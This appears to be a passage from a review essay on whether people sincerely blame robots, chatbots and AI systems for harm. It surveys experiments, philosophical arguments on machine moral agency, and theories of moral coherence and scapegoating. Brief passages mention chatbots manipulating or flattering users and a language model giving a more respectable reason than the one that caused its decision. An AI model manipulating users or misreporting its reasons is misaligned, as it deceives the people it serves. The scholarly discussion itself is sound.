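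The experiment supports the causal reading only weakly, because its question used the word "responsible" without qualification. As Kawai and colleagues acknowledge, that word can cover causation, blame, punishment and compensation. A participant who lost a few hundred yen may not have been blaming anyone in particular.

### Machines that know about the danger

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told participants what the machine knew, which the bail cases had not done. Their 513 American participants each read one version of a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser would pollute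 the groundwater, and in whether a dry season followed and many people became seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. This effect did not differ significantly between the robot, the employee and the company. Whether anyone fell ill had no significant overall effect. These results suggest that blaming the robot meant more than saying what it had caused. If that were all it meant, participants should have blamed the robot more when people fell ill, whatever it knew.

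The robot that knew about the pollution got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer had not expected this. The explanation they favour is that, after a real harm, people look beyond the robot for a human who is really responsible. If people who blamed the robot were only reporting what it had caused, they would have blamed it more when people fell ill, because it did more damage in that version.

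When the story said the robot knew it would pollute the water, participants agreed that it knew, but on average they did not agree that it wanted to. They gave much the same answers about the employee and the company. So if they were blaming the robot, it was for something closer to recklessness than to malice.

Stuart and Kneer then tested whether participants were speaking figuratively. Participants saw the story again and rated four sentences about Jarvis. One said that Jarvis "knew", and another put the word "knew" in quotation marks to signal that it wasn't meant literally. The other two said that Jarvis "had information" and "was aware". If participants had been speaking loosely about the robot, they could now prefer the quotation marks or the more cautious "had information" for the robot and keep the plain "knew" for the employee. But their preferences among the four sentences did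 not differ significantly between the robot, the employee and the company.

This is weaker evidence against the figure-of-speech reading than it may seem. Half of the stories said outright that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed that the robot "knew" may only have been remembering what they had read. They could also agree with all four sentences, since anyone who knows something has information about it, so they never had to choose between descriptions. And the sentences were about knowledge, so nobody had the chance to say that the robot deserved "blame" only in quotation marks.

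Stuart and Kneer also acknowledge that participants may have imagined a futuristic robot very like a person. Their robot had a man's name and made its own decisions, whereas the program that rejected the accountant's application had no name and little to decide.

In a follow-up, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart varied how much the robot could understand. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as potatoes, dollars and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more advanced version had those concepts too, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions, which it learned by, for example, connecting "distress" with a low battery. In every version, the robot was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway.

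The 347 participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less inclined to say that it had known people's health was at risk. The emotions made no significant difference. All the robots used the same fertiliser on the same fields, so they contributed equally to the outcome, but participants' blame varied with what the robots could understand. Participants apparently treated a lack of understanding as an excuse, as they might for a recruiter who never received a page of the application. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that people can sincerely assign moral blame to a machine.

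Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot becomes eligible for blame once it can represent what people think and feel. Their experiment doesn't isolate that ability, since the second robot also gained the relevant concepts and could converse. Participants may have cared only that the robot knew what pollution was.

Participants also judged it about equally wrong for each of the three robots to use the fertiliser, though they largely excused the simplest one from blame. Kneer and Stuart find this curious, because people normally call actions wrong, not mere events. But "wrong" can also mean "mistaken". Participants may have applied both standards to the same machine, judging that using the fertiliser was the wrong output whichever robot produced it, and then asking separately whether that robot could have known better.

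These results may differ from those of the bail study because the participants were told different things. People who read only that a machine took part in a bad outcome seem to base their blame on what the machine caused. If they also read that the machine understood the risk, they use that information much as they would for a person.

### Losing twenty dollars to a robot

Participants in these experiments read about harm to strangers. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) arranged for a robot to wrong the participants themselves. Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that shook hands, taught them about bonsai trees, asked them to move a ball for it, and joked about their shoes.

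Robovie then kept score in a scavenger hunt, with a prize of $20 for anyone who found seven items in two minutes. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie told each participant that they had found only five items, and insisted its count was right when people objected. A hidden person controlled the robot's speech and movements throughout, according to the full script, which Kahn, Kanda and colleagues published the next year in *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013).

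The University of Washington's press statement about the experiment, *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), reports that some participants accused Robovie of lying or cheating. A liar has to know the truth, so this appears to be a moral charge. The 50-minute interviews that followed are better evidence of what the participants thought, because people may say things in an argument over $20 that they would take back an hour later.

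In the interviews, 65% of the participants held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average they held it less accountable than a human who had done the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give them their change. The vending machine also costs people money, so participants should have treated it and the robot alike if they were only reporting what caused their loss. At least some of them were therefore doing more than naming a cause when they blamed the robot.

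It's hard to say how far people mean it when they hold a robot responsible. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that participants split evenly between calling Robovie a technology and calling it something between a technology and a living being. Half thought it was conscious, and about 30% thought it had emotions. About three-quarters said they could forgive it, which would normally imply that it had done something to forgive. But one participant quoted by Kahn and colleagues compared forgiving the robot to forgiving a dog for getting mud on the furniture, where you tell yourself that it's just a dog, or just a robot. In Strawson's account, that kind of excuse exempts someone from resentment altogether. Another participant called Robovie "accountable because that's his job", which sounds more like role responsibility than blame.

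The results suggest that people mean it when they blame a robot, but that they blame it less than they would a human. Kahn and colleagues propose that social robots may belong to a new category, between machines and people. They may be right, but participants who were unsure what Robovie was would also have given it an intermediate score.

The hidden operator makes the results slightly harder to interpret. The interviewers finished by asking participants whether they thought a person had been controlling the robot, and anyone who suspected this may have been blaming that person. The operator also let Robovie converse far better than a robot could have done alone in 2012, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people judged machines at the time. It may be a better guide to how they judge current machines, which can hold a conversation without help.

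### Chatbots

Some chatbot users do blame the machine. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, notes that people who notice a manipulative trick in an ordinary website or app overwhelmingly blame the company or its designers. Many of the chatbot users in the study also blamed the company, but others blamed the model, themselves, or several parties at once. One said that "both the model and the company have responsibility". Some thought the company's warnings about possible errors were an attempt to deflect blame.

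Manipulation implies an aim, so a user who blames the model for it may be making a moral charge. But she may also be making a causal claim, that the manipulation came from the model and not from a designer's decision. That could be a reasonable distinction, because an app's designers usually choose its tricks deliberately, whereas a chatbot may flatter or pressure its users without anyone having decided that it should.

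When researchers ask about chatbots in general, people mostly deny that chatbots are responsible. The average rating in *Who's Sorry Now* was low, but participants disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation was 1.51, and the scores of the participants quoted in the study range from 1.0 to 5.86. A minority of users may well think that chatbots are responsible for what they do, and those users would naturally mean it when they blame one.

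Chatbots' wording could also affect what users say. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that chatbots routinely produce text in the form of an apology, and argues that they aren't the kind of moral agents that can really apologise. A user who reads "I'm sorry, that was my mistake" may reply that it was the chatbot's mistake. She may be taking the apology at face value, or just continuing the conversation in the chatbot's terms.

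General questions also leave out much of what seemed to matter in the experiments with robots. Unlike someone filling in a questionnaire about chatbots, a user who has corrected one twice and then watched it repeat the error has lost something and has reason to think it knew better. She could believe that chatbots in general are only programs and still mean it when she blames this one.

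## Reluctance to treat machines as moral agents

Reluctance to treat machines as moral agents can mean an unwillingness to let them make moral decisions, a belief that they can't deserve blame, or a refusal to punish them. People can have any of these attitudes without the others. The accountant whom the screening program rejected might think no program should decide who gets a job, and still blame this one for getting her case wrong. She might also blame it but see no point in punishing it.

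### Letting machines decide

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray ran nine studies on whether people want machines to make decisions that affect someone's life or freedom. In the first six, participants from the United States and Canada each read about either a person or a machine making such a decision. They rated whether it was appropriate for that person or machine to make the decision, whether that person or machine should be the one to make it, and whether this should be forbidden. The table shows the average scores, from 1 (least acceptable) to 5 (most acceptable).

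| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, averaged over a good and a bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

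In the surgery stories, a car has hit a boy named Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. The doctor and the machine make the same choice with the same result, yet participants preferred the doctor to decide, both when Jason died and when he recovered. This is evidence against the explanation that people prefer the doctor because they expect machines to decide badly. It doesn't quite rule that out, because someone can accept that a machine got one case right and still expect it to get the next one wrong.

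Bigman and Gray attribute this reluctance to a belief that moral decisions require a complete mind, which machines seem to lack. In the parole study, participants rated a supercomputer called CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. When Bigman and Gray adjusted for ratings of mind, no significant gap in acceptability remained in several studies, including the one in which Jason dies. Part of the gap remained in the parole study and the larger missile study.

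Perceived agency helped explain the gap in every case, and perceived experience did so in all but the successful surgery. In Gray and colleagues' earlier survey, perceived experience was linked mainly to being someone others can wrong. These results suggest that people also want moral decision-makers to be able to feel, perhaps because they expect them to care about the people affected.

Some of the stories pushed participants towards this answer by describing the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". But when Bigman and Gray repeated the first missile study without such descriptions, they got nearly the same scores. A bigger problem is that disliking the idea of a machine making the decision may lead participants to rate its mind lower. To find out, researchers have to vary how much feeling people see in the machine and check whether that affects how willing they are to let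 it decide.

Bigman and Gray used HealthComp, the computer in the surgery story, to test whether people would be more willing to accept a machine as a moral decision-maker if it seemed to feel more. Some participants heard it say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, and others heard it say in an expressive voice that it did. Participants rated the expressive version higher on experience (1.95 versus 1.14) but not significantly higher on acceptability (2.43 versus 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerved people, which cancelled out any benefit. Participants may also not have believed that the computer had emotions, since 1.95 is still a low score. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the idea that seeming to feel more would make machines more acceptable.

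People accepted a machine more readily when a human had the final say. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery, 64 chose the doctor with advice from HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone.

A better record also made people more willing to choose the machine, but only when they could compare it directly with a doctor. When the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95%, 72% chose it, but more than a quarter still preferred a doctor who failed five times as often. Other participants rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A 95% success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a machine would be like the first group, while a patient who hears only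 that a machine will decide is closer to the second.

These studies predate the spread of chatbots, so they may overstate or understate how strongly people feel today. Bigman and Gray also tested only decisions with moral stakes, so they can't tell whether the aversion is specific to morality. And people can refuse to give a machine authority yet still blame it, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha found in their bail study.

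### Deciding whether blame makes sense

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later studied why some people blame machines and others don't. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 Americans. The first story is similar to the accountant's. A firm's AI system for hiring software developers rejects an applicant named Taylor. Some participants read no reason for the rejection, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and others read that the system rejected her because she was a woman. In the other two experiments, a hospital's AI system wrongly ranked Taylor as a non-critical patient, and she either received medication after a long wait or died.

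Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its deployer each deserved, and then explained each rating. They blamed the developer and the deployer more when the system gave a discriminatory reason, but across the three experiments this had almost no effect on how much they blamed the system itself. Taylor's death increased blame for the system somewhat, but had a larger effect on blame for the hospital.

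A discriminatory reason would probably count heavily against a human recruiter. Lima and colleagues suggest that people attribute less prejudice to a machine because they don't think it has a mind capable of prejudice. Participants may have seen the machine's reason as a fact about what somebody had built, which is closer to the computational standard.

The explanations suggested a different source of disagreement. The researchers sorted 993 of them, some into more than one category:

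| What participants said about blaming the AI system | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| It only does what people programmed it to do, or people made it | 45% |
| It made the decision, or it is to blame | 42% |
| People should have overseen it, or its user is to blame | 20% |
| Nobody can blame a machine | 18% |

Lima and colleagues conclude that people first ask whether it is appropriate to blame a machine at all, and then fall into three groups. Those who think it is appropriate blame the machine about as much as the people involved, while those who don't assign it almost no blame. The third group sees the machine as a subordinate of its developer and deployer, and blames it moderately. In the path model, people also have to decide whether an agent is eligible for blame, but they rarely need to think about that when the agent is an adult human recruiter.

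The explanations predicted blame much better than the stories did. A statistical model that included both accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the system, and one without the explanations accounted for only 3%. But part of this result is circular, because the category for people who accept blaming machines included answers such as "the system is to blame". Participants also gave their ratings before their reasons, so someone could have felt that the system didn't deserve blame and only afterwards thought of the principle that software can't be blamed.

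The category also included answers like "the AI made the judgment". Such answers resemble the main reason the computer science students gave in 1995, that the computer had taken part in the events, and may mean only that the system was a cause. So some people in the group that accepts blaming machines may not consider them moral agents.

The finding that people are divided is better supported than the claim about which judgment comes first. It also affects how we should interpret other experiments, since a moderate average rating for a machine's blame could come from a population that mostly blames it moderately, or from one in which some people blame it fully and others refuse to blame it at all.

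These beliefs may be hard to change. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that the hospital's system had learned which patients to prioritise, without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision.

### Punishing a machine

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 3,559 participants. People wanted to punish automated systems even though they didn't attribute any mental state to them and doubted that the punishment would work.

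This combination is odd under the juridical standard, since a court that found no mental state in a defendant would usually have no grounds for punishing him. But people can want something without thinking they have a good reason for it. They may also want to punish a machine to benefit the victim or everyone watching, in which case the machine's mind matters less.

Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, report that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it, but feel less satisfied that justice has prevailed than when they punish a person. This is probably because machines are not capable of "experiencing punishment", as the full title adds, so switching off a program doesn't satisfy someone who wants the offender to suffer.

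### The retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that the wish to punish will cause trouble as machines become more autonomous. As *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) sets out his argument, self-learning machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do, and sometimes no programmer, user or owner had enough control over the machine to be responsible either. Some harms therefore fall into a responsibility gap. But when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody morally responsible and punish them. In these cases they will look for a culprit and there won't be one, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

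Danaher worries that people may then blame a programmer who took every reasonable precaution. They may also blame the machine and excuse a careless owner, and manufacturers could encourage them to do so. If harms repeatedly go unpunished, people may lose trust in the law.

In an earlier argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow also relied on the claim that nobody can punish a machine. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He thought that perhaps neither the programmer nor the commanding officer would deserve blame, and that people would be reluctant to hold the aircraft morally responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting argument against military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment objection".

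Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general each were.

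Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods in all three countries, with the largest difference in Germany and the smallest in the United States. But they were still willing to hold EMEX2 responsible. Its average score was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan. Participants rated causal responsibility separately and gave different answers, so their moral responsibility ratings probably didn't just reflect what they thought had caused the deaths.

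Participants held General Smith more morally responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods. As a result, the average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions. The higher rating for the general contradicts Kneer and Christen's statement at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, though participants did hold him less responsible for EMEX2's attack than they held Woods for his own.

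Kneer and Christen take these results as support for Danaher's claim that people want someone to blame. The results partly support it, since participants assigned as much responsibility overall when one of the two parties was a machine. But Kneer and Christen did not ask participants whether anyone should be punished, so we have to rely on Lima, Cha and colleagues for evidence of a wish to punish. Participants also had two candidates for blame and held both responsible, so the experiment did not show people searching in vain for a culprit.

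The results fit better with Danaher's worry that people will blame the wrong party. If machines can't deserve blame, participants were wrong to give EMEX2 a share of it. And if Eng and Yam are right, people may remain dissatisfied after punishing the machine, so the gap could persist.

### The argument from mental states

Whether participants were wrong to hold EMEX2 responsible depends on a philosophical argument, which in its simplest form goes like this:

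1. An agent is morally responsible for what it does only if it acts from mental states of its own, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Computers have only the purposes that their makers and users give them.
3. Therefore, computers are not morally responsible for what they do.

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), gives one of the fullest defences of this reluctance. She takes from the philosophy of action five conditions that behaviour must meet before we can judge it morally. The agent must have an internal mental state, which includes an intention to act, and it must act outwardly. The internal state must cause the outward behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must be on someone who can be helped or harmed.

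Johnson grants that computers meet the last four conditions. When the screening program rejects the accountant, something inside the machine causes an output, and the output harms her. But the program lacks a mental state, and in particular an intention to act.

To show why the intention matters, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her and could pick up a gun, but only John shoots. In Johnson's view, John differs from Jack because he freely formed an intention to act, and we hold him responsible because he was free not to.

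Johnson thinks that computers, unlike stones, are not morally neutral, because designers build them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways and users put them to work for their own ends. She compares them to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded when she stepped on it. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that learns by itself to break into other computers. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but that only means they are taking a risk. She concludes that we should judge the designer, the program and the user together.

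Johnson's argument is weakest on machines that learn. Some philosophers argue that unpredictable computers might have something like human freedom. Johnson replies that we can't know whether they are free in the way that matters morally, and she admits that human freedom is also somewhat mysterious. Yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own, which is too certain if we can't know whether they are free.

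Bryson and Kime, in *Just an Artifact*, also defend the view that a computer's purposes belong to the people behind it, though they do not spell out an argument about mental states. They think that people identify too closely with AI because they have long defined humanity by language, mathematics and reason, which machines now also display. This leads people to assume that an intelligent machine must want power, as people do. But the chess computer Deep Blue could beat nearly everyone without representing power or human society, and a computer worm that crowds out other programs does not intend to do so, just as a bomb does not intend to destroy a city. They say the real danger is that the people who control such systems will misuse them through carelessness or malice.

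Bryson and Kime's explanation may account for why people are tempted to see a machine as a moral agent, but the belief could still be true even if people hold it for a bad reason. The explanation also fits some of the experiments poorly. Bigman and Gray's participants hardly identified with CompNet, since they gave it close to the lowest possible score for experience. The explanation is more plausible for a chatbot, which uses language fluently and says "I".

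### Replies to the argument

In earlier work with Johnson, the philosopher Thomas Powers stopped short of calling computers moral agents, but in *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (Powers, 2013) he argued that in principle they could be. He accepts that a moral agent must act for its own reasons, which is close to the first premise, but he argues against the second.

Powers assumes that human minds are entirely physical, which would mean that people have no soul or other special ingredient that computers must lack. He distinguishes external intentional states, such as the meaning of a sentence on a screen, from internal ones, which belong to the agent and cause what it does. Every designed object has the external kind, because its designer had something in mind. Powers thinks a suitably advanced computer could also have the internal kind.

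Suppose a computer represents that Jones is standing at a certain spot and that Jones is to be killed, and these states cause it to kill him. Powers says that if the software is working normally, we would be tempted to treat the computer as a moral agent. We might object that nobody can find a reason by looking inside a computer, but Powers replies that nobody can find one by looking inside a brain either. We know other people's reasons only through what they say and do, and he sees no evidence that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it.

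This is a good reply to anyone who thinks computers could never have purposes of their own, but a lack of evidence against such purposes isn't evidence that any computer has them. Powers also argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, since even a book has contents without being conscious of them. But by his own distinction, a book's meaning is external and comes from its author, so the example doesn't show that something could have reasons of its own without being conscious.

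Powers also seems to define moral agency too broadly. He says a moral agent is someone who acts from her own reasons to help or harm somebody. A two-year-old who hits her brother because she wants his toy seems to qualify, yet Powers says that small children are not moral agents because they lack the necessary rational ability. So having one's own reasons cannot be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter test by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested that a responsible computer would have to be able to think about its own beliefs and desires. He thought that HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would pass.

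Stahl, in *Responsible computers* (2006), disputes the first premise without claiming that computers have minds. In his view, responsibility is something people ascribe to each other, mainly to deter bad behaviour and encourage good. We require a responsible person to be rational and have emotions because threats and rewards wouldn't work on them otherwise. He thinks that if holding a computer responsible also had good effects, we could do so without settling whether it has a mind. He calls this "quasi-responsibility" to make clear that it is not responsibility in the full sense.

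He has in mind cases like the planning software of a multinational company, which so many people have built and adapted over the years that it may be impossible to trace a decision to any of them. If the software did serious harm, people could blame it directly, make financial claims against it, or "sentence" it by banning its use. Its owners would then have a reason to replace it, even if nobody could prove that any particular person was at fault.

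As Stahl admits, a computer has no fear, so the threat of punishment can't deter it, and any sanction must eventually affect people. It is therefore unclear what we gain by calling the computer responsible when we could ban the software and make the company pay. Treating a computer as quasi-responsible is also closer to what Strawson called managing someone than to resenting him. Quasi-responsibility may be a useful legal or administrative device, but it does little to show that people who sincerely blame a machine are right. It is also justified only if it has good effects, and participants in Lima, Cha and colleagues' study doubted that punishing a machine would work.

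Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that machines can be moral agents without having minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they compare machines to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life and another dog can damage property, so each is the source of something morally good or bad. We correct the second dog without thinking it is morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders call an artificial system a moral agent if, described at a suitable level of detail, it interacts with its surroundings, operates autonomously and adapts. They say we can hold such a system accountable by modifying or deleting it.

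This does not refute either premise or the conclusion that computers are not responsible. Floridi and Sanders reject a further inference people often make, that something that is not responsible is not a moral agent. They can do this because they use "moral agent" in a less demanding sense than Johnson does, and much of their disagreement with her is about which sense is more useful. They think theirs lets us deal with a harmful system without first finding a guilty human. Johnson thinks treating a computer as an independent agent hides the people who made and used it. The comparison with dogs gives her some support, since people who correct a dog usually also blame its owner.

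### Present AI systems

Philosophers still widely agree that current computers are not moral agents in the sense that would make them morally responsible, but they agree much less on why, according to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies", which may act like moral agents but cannot feel anything. This is a stricter version of the first premise, and it contradicts Powers's view that consciousness is unnecessary. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä defended something closer to the second premise in 2019, arguing that a robot cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because its abilities come from engineering and programming.

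Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote *Just an Artifact*, made a different argument in 2018. According to the same encyclopedia entry, she thinks it may well be possible to build a machine with the abilities of a moral agent, but that people can choose whether to build such machines and whether to treat them as responsible. She sees no good reason to do either. Her objection would stand even if Powers were right about what computers could become.

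The second premise is harder to defend for large language models than for the programs Johnson discussed. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text rather than writing a rule for each answer, so it is not very accurate to say that the models have only the purposes people gave them. But behaviour that nobody intended doesn't necessarily show that a machine has purposes of its own. Nobody intends a bug in a spreadsheet, for example, and we don't conclude from the wrong total that the spreadsheet has its own purposes.

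In his 2026 argument against holding language models responsible, Keshet claims that randomness is not choice, which is much like Johnson's reply to those who see freedom in unpredictable computers. He also claims that the models do not act for reasons. This is more open to challenge, because a language model asked why it rejected an application can give a reason, and sometimes a good one. By Powers's standard, that reason would count only if it had caused the rejection. A model that rejected the accountant for one reason and then gave a more respectable one would not meet that standard, though recruiters sometimes do the same.

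## The need for moral coherence

Suppose the rejected accountant is sure that someone deserves blame for what happened to her. She also thinks that the blame belongs to whoever made the decision, that the screening program made it, and that a program can't deserve blame. These beliefs can't all be true. She could give up any one of them, and she may do it to make the rest consistent rather than because she has evidence against it.

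Some psychologists think that people often deal with moral conflicts by looking for a consistent story. If they are right, this could help explain whom people blame when a computer does harm, and perhaps also why they judge computers and people by different standards.

### Fitting the facts to the verdict

Clark, Chen and Ditto presented this idea in a 2015 review, *Moral coherence processes*, and Liu, Wojcik and Ditto stated it more fully in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. In their account, a view of events is morally coherent when the people and their acts are as good or bad as the outcome, so that bad outcomes come from bad acts. Many events don't fit this pattern. If a driver's brakes fail and the car kills a pedestrian, the outcome is terrible but the driver may have done nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues predict that observers will be more comfortable if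 they can blame someone. An observer might decide that the driver must have noticed something odd about the brakes that morning.

The theory builds on Leon Festinger's work in the 1950s on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Under the theory, people can reason from facts to a verdict, as when someone learns that the driver ignored a warning light and blames him. They can also reason in the other direction, blaming the driver first and then finding it more likely that he ignored a warning light. People keep adjusting their beliefs until the beliefs fit together.

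Some of the evidence comes from a survey of more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education. Those who thought a policy was wrong in itself also expected it to do little good and much harm. This may simply mean that people base their moral views on consequences. To find out, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing that capital punishment is inherently right or inherently wrong, without mentioning its effects. Readers of the essay against it came to think that executions were less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. The essay in favour had the opposite effect. The change in readers' moral views had apparently changed their factual beliefs.

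For computers, the more important question is whether a wish to blame can change what people believe about the one they blame. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) asked people about a driver who was speeding home when he had an accident that also had other causes. People named the driver as the primary cause more often when he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than when it was an anniversary present for his parents. His reason for speeding shouldn't affect how much the speeding contributed to the accident. Some participants might have suspected that he had taken some of the cocaine, though, which would make their answers more reasonable.

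In *Free to punish*, Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) argue that the wish to hold wrongdoers responsible strengthens belief in free will. Students who thought a classmate had cheated in an exam reported a stronger belief in free will than students who had heard nothing about cheating. In *A motivated account of free will belief*, Clark also found that people thought morally bad historical figures had more freedom of choice than good ones. If a wish to blame can have this effect, it might also lead people to think a machine could have chosen otherwise.

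Later attempts to repeat these results had mixed success. Monroe and Ysidron (2019) confirmed that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does nothing unusual. But they argue that any departure from a norm has this effect, whether good, bad or just strange. A man who walks to work backwards also seems to be exercising his will, even if nobody wants to punish him. In reply, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021) reported 14 new studies with 4,014 participants that supported the original theory, but conceded that the evidence was "not dispositive". The dispute matters for machines because they often behave strangely. If Monroe and Ysidron are right, a chatbot that writes something bizarre might seem to have a will of its own even when it harms no one.

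### Similar theories

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, developed his earlier findings into the culpable control model. In this model, people who hear about a harmful event look for signs of how much control someone had over it, and they immediately like or dislike what they find. If they dislike it, they review the evidence in a way that favours blame, which Alicke calls blame validation. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, say that people revise their standards of evidence to support an initial hypothesis that someone is to blame.

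Culpable control is a theory about a bias towards blame. Moral coherence is broader, because it also covers beliefs about how much harm an act does, and because beliefs can become consistent without anyone getting more blame. If Alicke's model is right, someone who dislikes AI and reads about the accountant will exaggerate how much control the program had. Moral coherence could also lead them to exaggerate how much the accountant suffered, or how reckless the company was to use the program.

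Kurt Gray and his colleagues proposed that people understand wrongdoing as involving an agent who does something and a victim who suffers from it. When people can see only one of the two, they infer the other, a process called dyadic completion. After a natural disaster, for instance, people may blame God for the victims' suffering. Liu and colleagues consider this very similar to their own theory. In an earlier reply to Gray, Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) welcomed dyadic completion but thought Gray's approach did not adequately account for real moral judgments, in which people struggle when their principles conflict with the consequences.

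People who see a victim can satisfy their need for moral coherence by looking for an agent or by deciding that the victim deserved it. Someone who hears about the accountant's rejection might conclude that she can't have been a very good accountant. The need to complete the pair would only lead people to look for an agent.

Scapegoating has more to do with the person assigning the blame. In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012) define it as blaming a person or group too much for a bad outcome, and propose two motives. People may want to feel less guilty about their own part in the outcome, or they may want a clear explanation for something that otherwise seems inexplicable, so that they feel more in control. The researchers described environmental destruction or climate change either as the result of people's own harmful actions, which increased scapegoating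 through guilt, or as having unknown causes, which increased it through a weaker sense of control. In *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild and colleagues argue that moral outrage can also reduce guilt. Americans who learn that people like themselves have harmed the working class may feel less guilty after becoming angry at illegal immigrants instead.

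The manager who bought the screening program has an obvious reason to use it as a scapegoat, and a newspaper reader has much less of one, but a wish for coherence could affect both. Scapegoating to relieve guilt also differs from scapegoating to regain a sense of control. To relieve the manager's guilt, the program must take some of the blame that would otherwise be his, which is difficult if he thinks programs can't deserve any. If he only wants to feel in control again, it may be enough to hear that someone found a bug and fixed it.

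### Ways out of the conflict

People could make their beliefs about a harmful computer consistent in at least four ways. Suppose hospital software ranks an urgent patient as non-urgent, and the patient dies while waiting.

The patient's son might decide that the software can be guilty after all. To do so, he has to see more of a mind in it, for example by believing that it understood how ill his father was. He might instead blame a person, such as the nurse who trusted the ranking or the director who bought the software. He would then tend to believe that person had more control than he first thought. Or he might call the death an accident, but then he has to believe that nobody could have foreseen it.

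The remaining option is to judge the software by the computational standard. The son can say that it was badly defective and that the hospital must stop using it, without deciding whether it was guilty. This removes the contradiction but leaves him without a culprit, which may partly explain Eng and Yam's finding that people feel less satisfied that justice has prevailed when they punish a machine.

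People may judge machines by a separate standard simply because they apply a familiar way of judging equipment to software, rather than because the standard spares them this conflict. They also judge toasters by whether they work, and few of them adopted that standard to escape such a conflict. To support the coherence explanation, researchers would have to show that people turn to the computational standard more readily when the conflict is stronger.

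The son might give the software a low blame rating because he blames the nurse, because he thinks the death was an accident, or because he doesn't think the question of blame applies to software. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would also have to ask what he thinks the software knew, how much control the nurse had and whether anyone could have foreseen the death.

### People who fail with a computer's help

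*Are Computers Scapegoats* (Moon and Nass, 1998) reported the first of the experiments that test these ideas most directly on computers. It examined self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame someone or something else for failure. Moon and Nass assigned 80 people to different versions of a task, varying whether the computer's personality resembled the user's, how much control the user had, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

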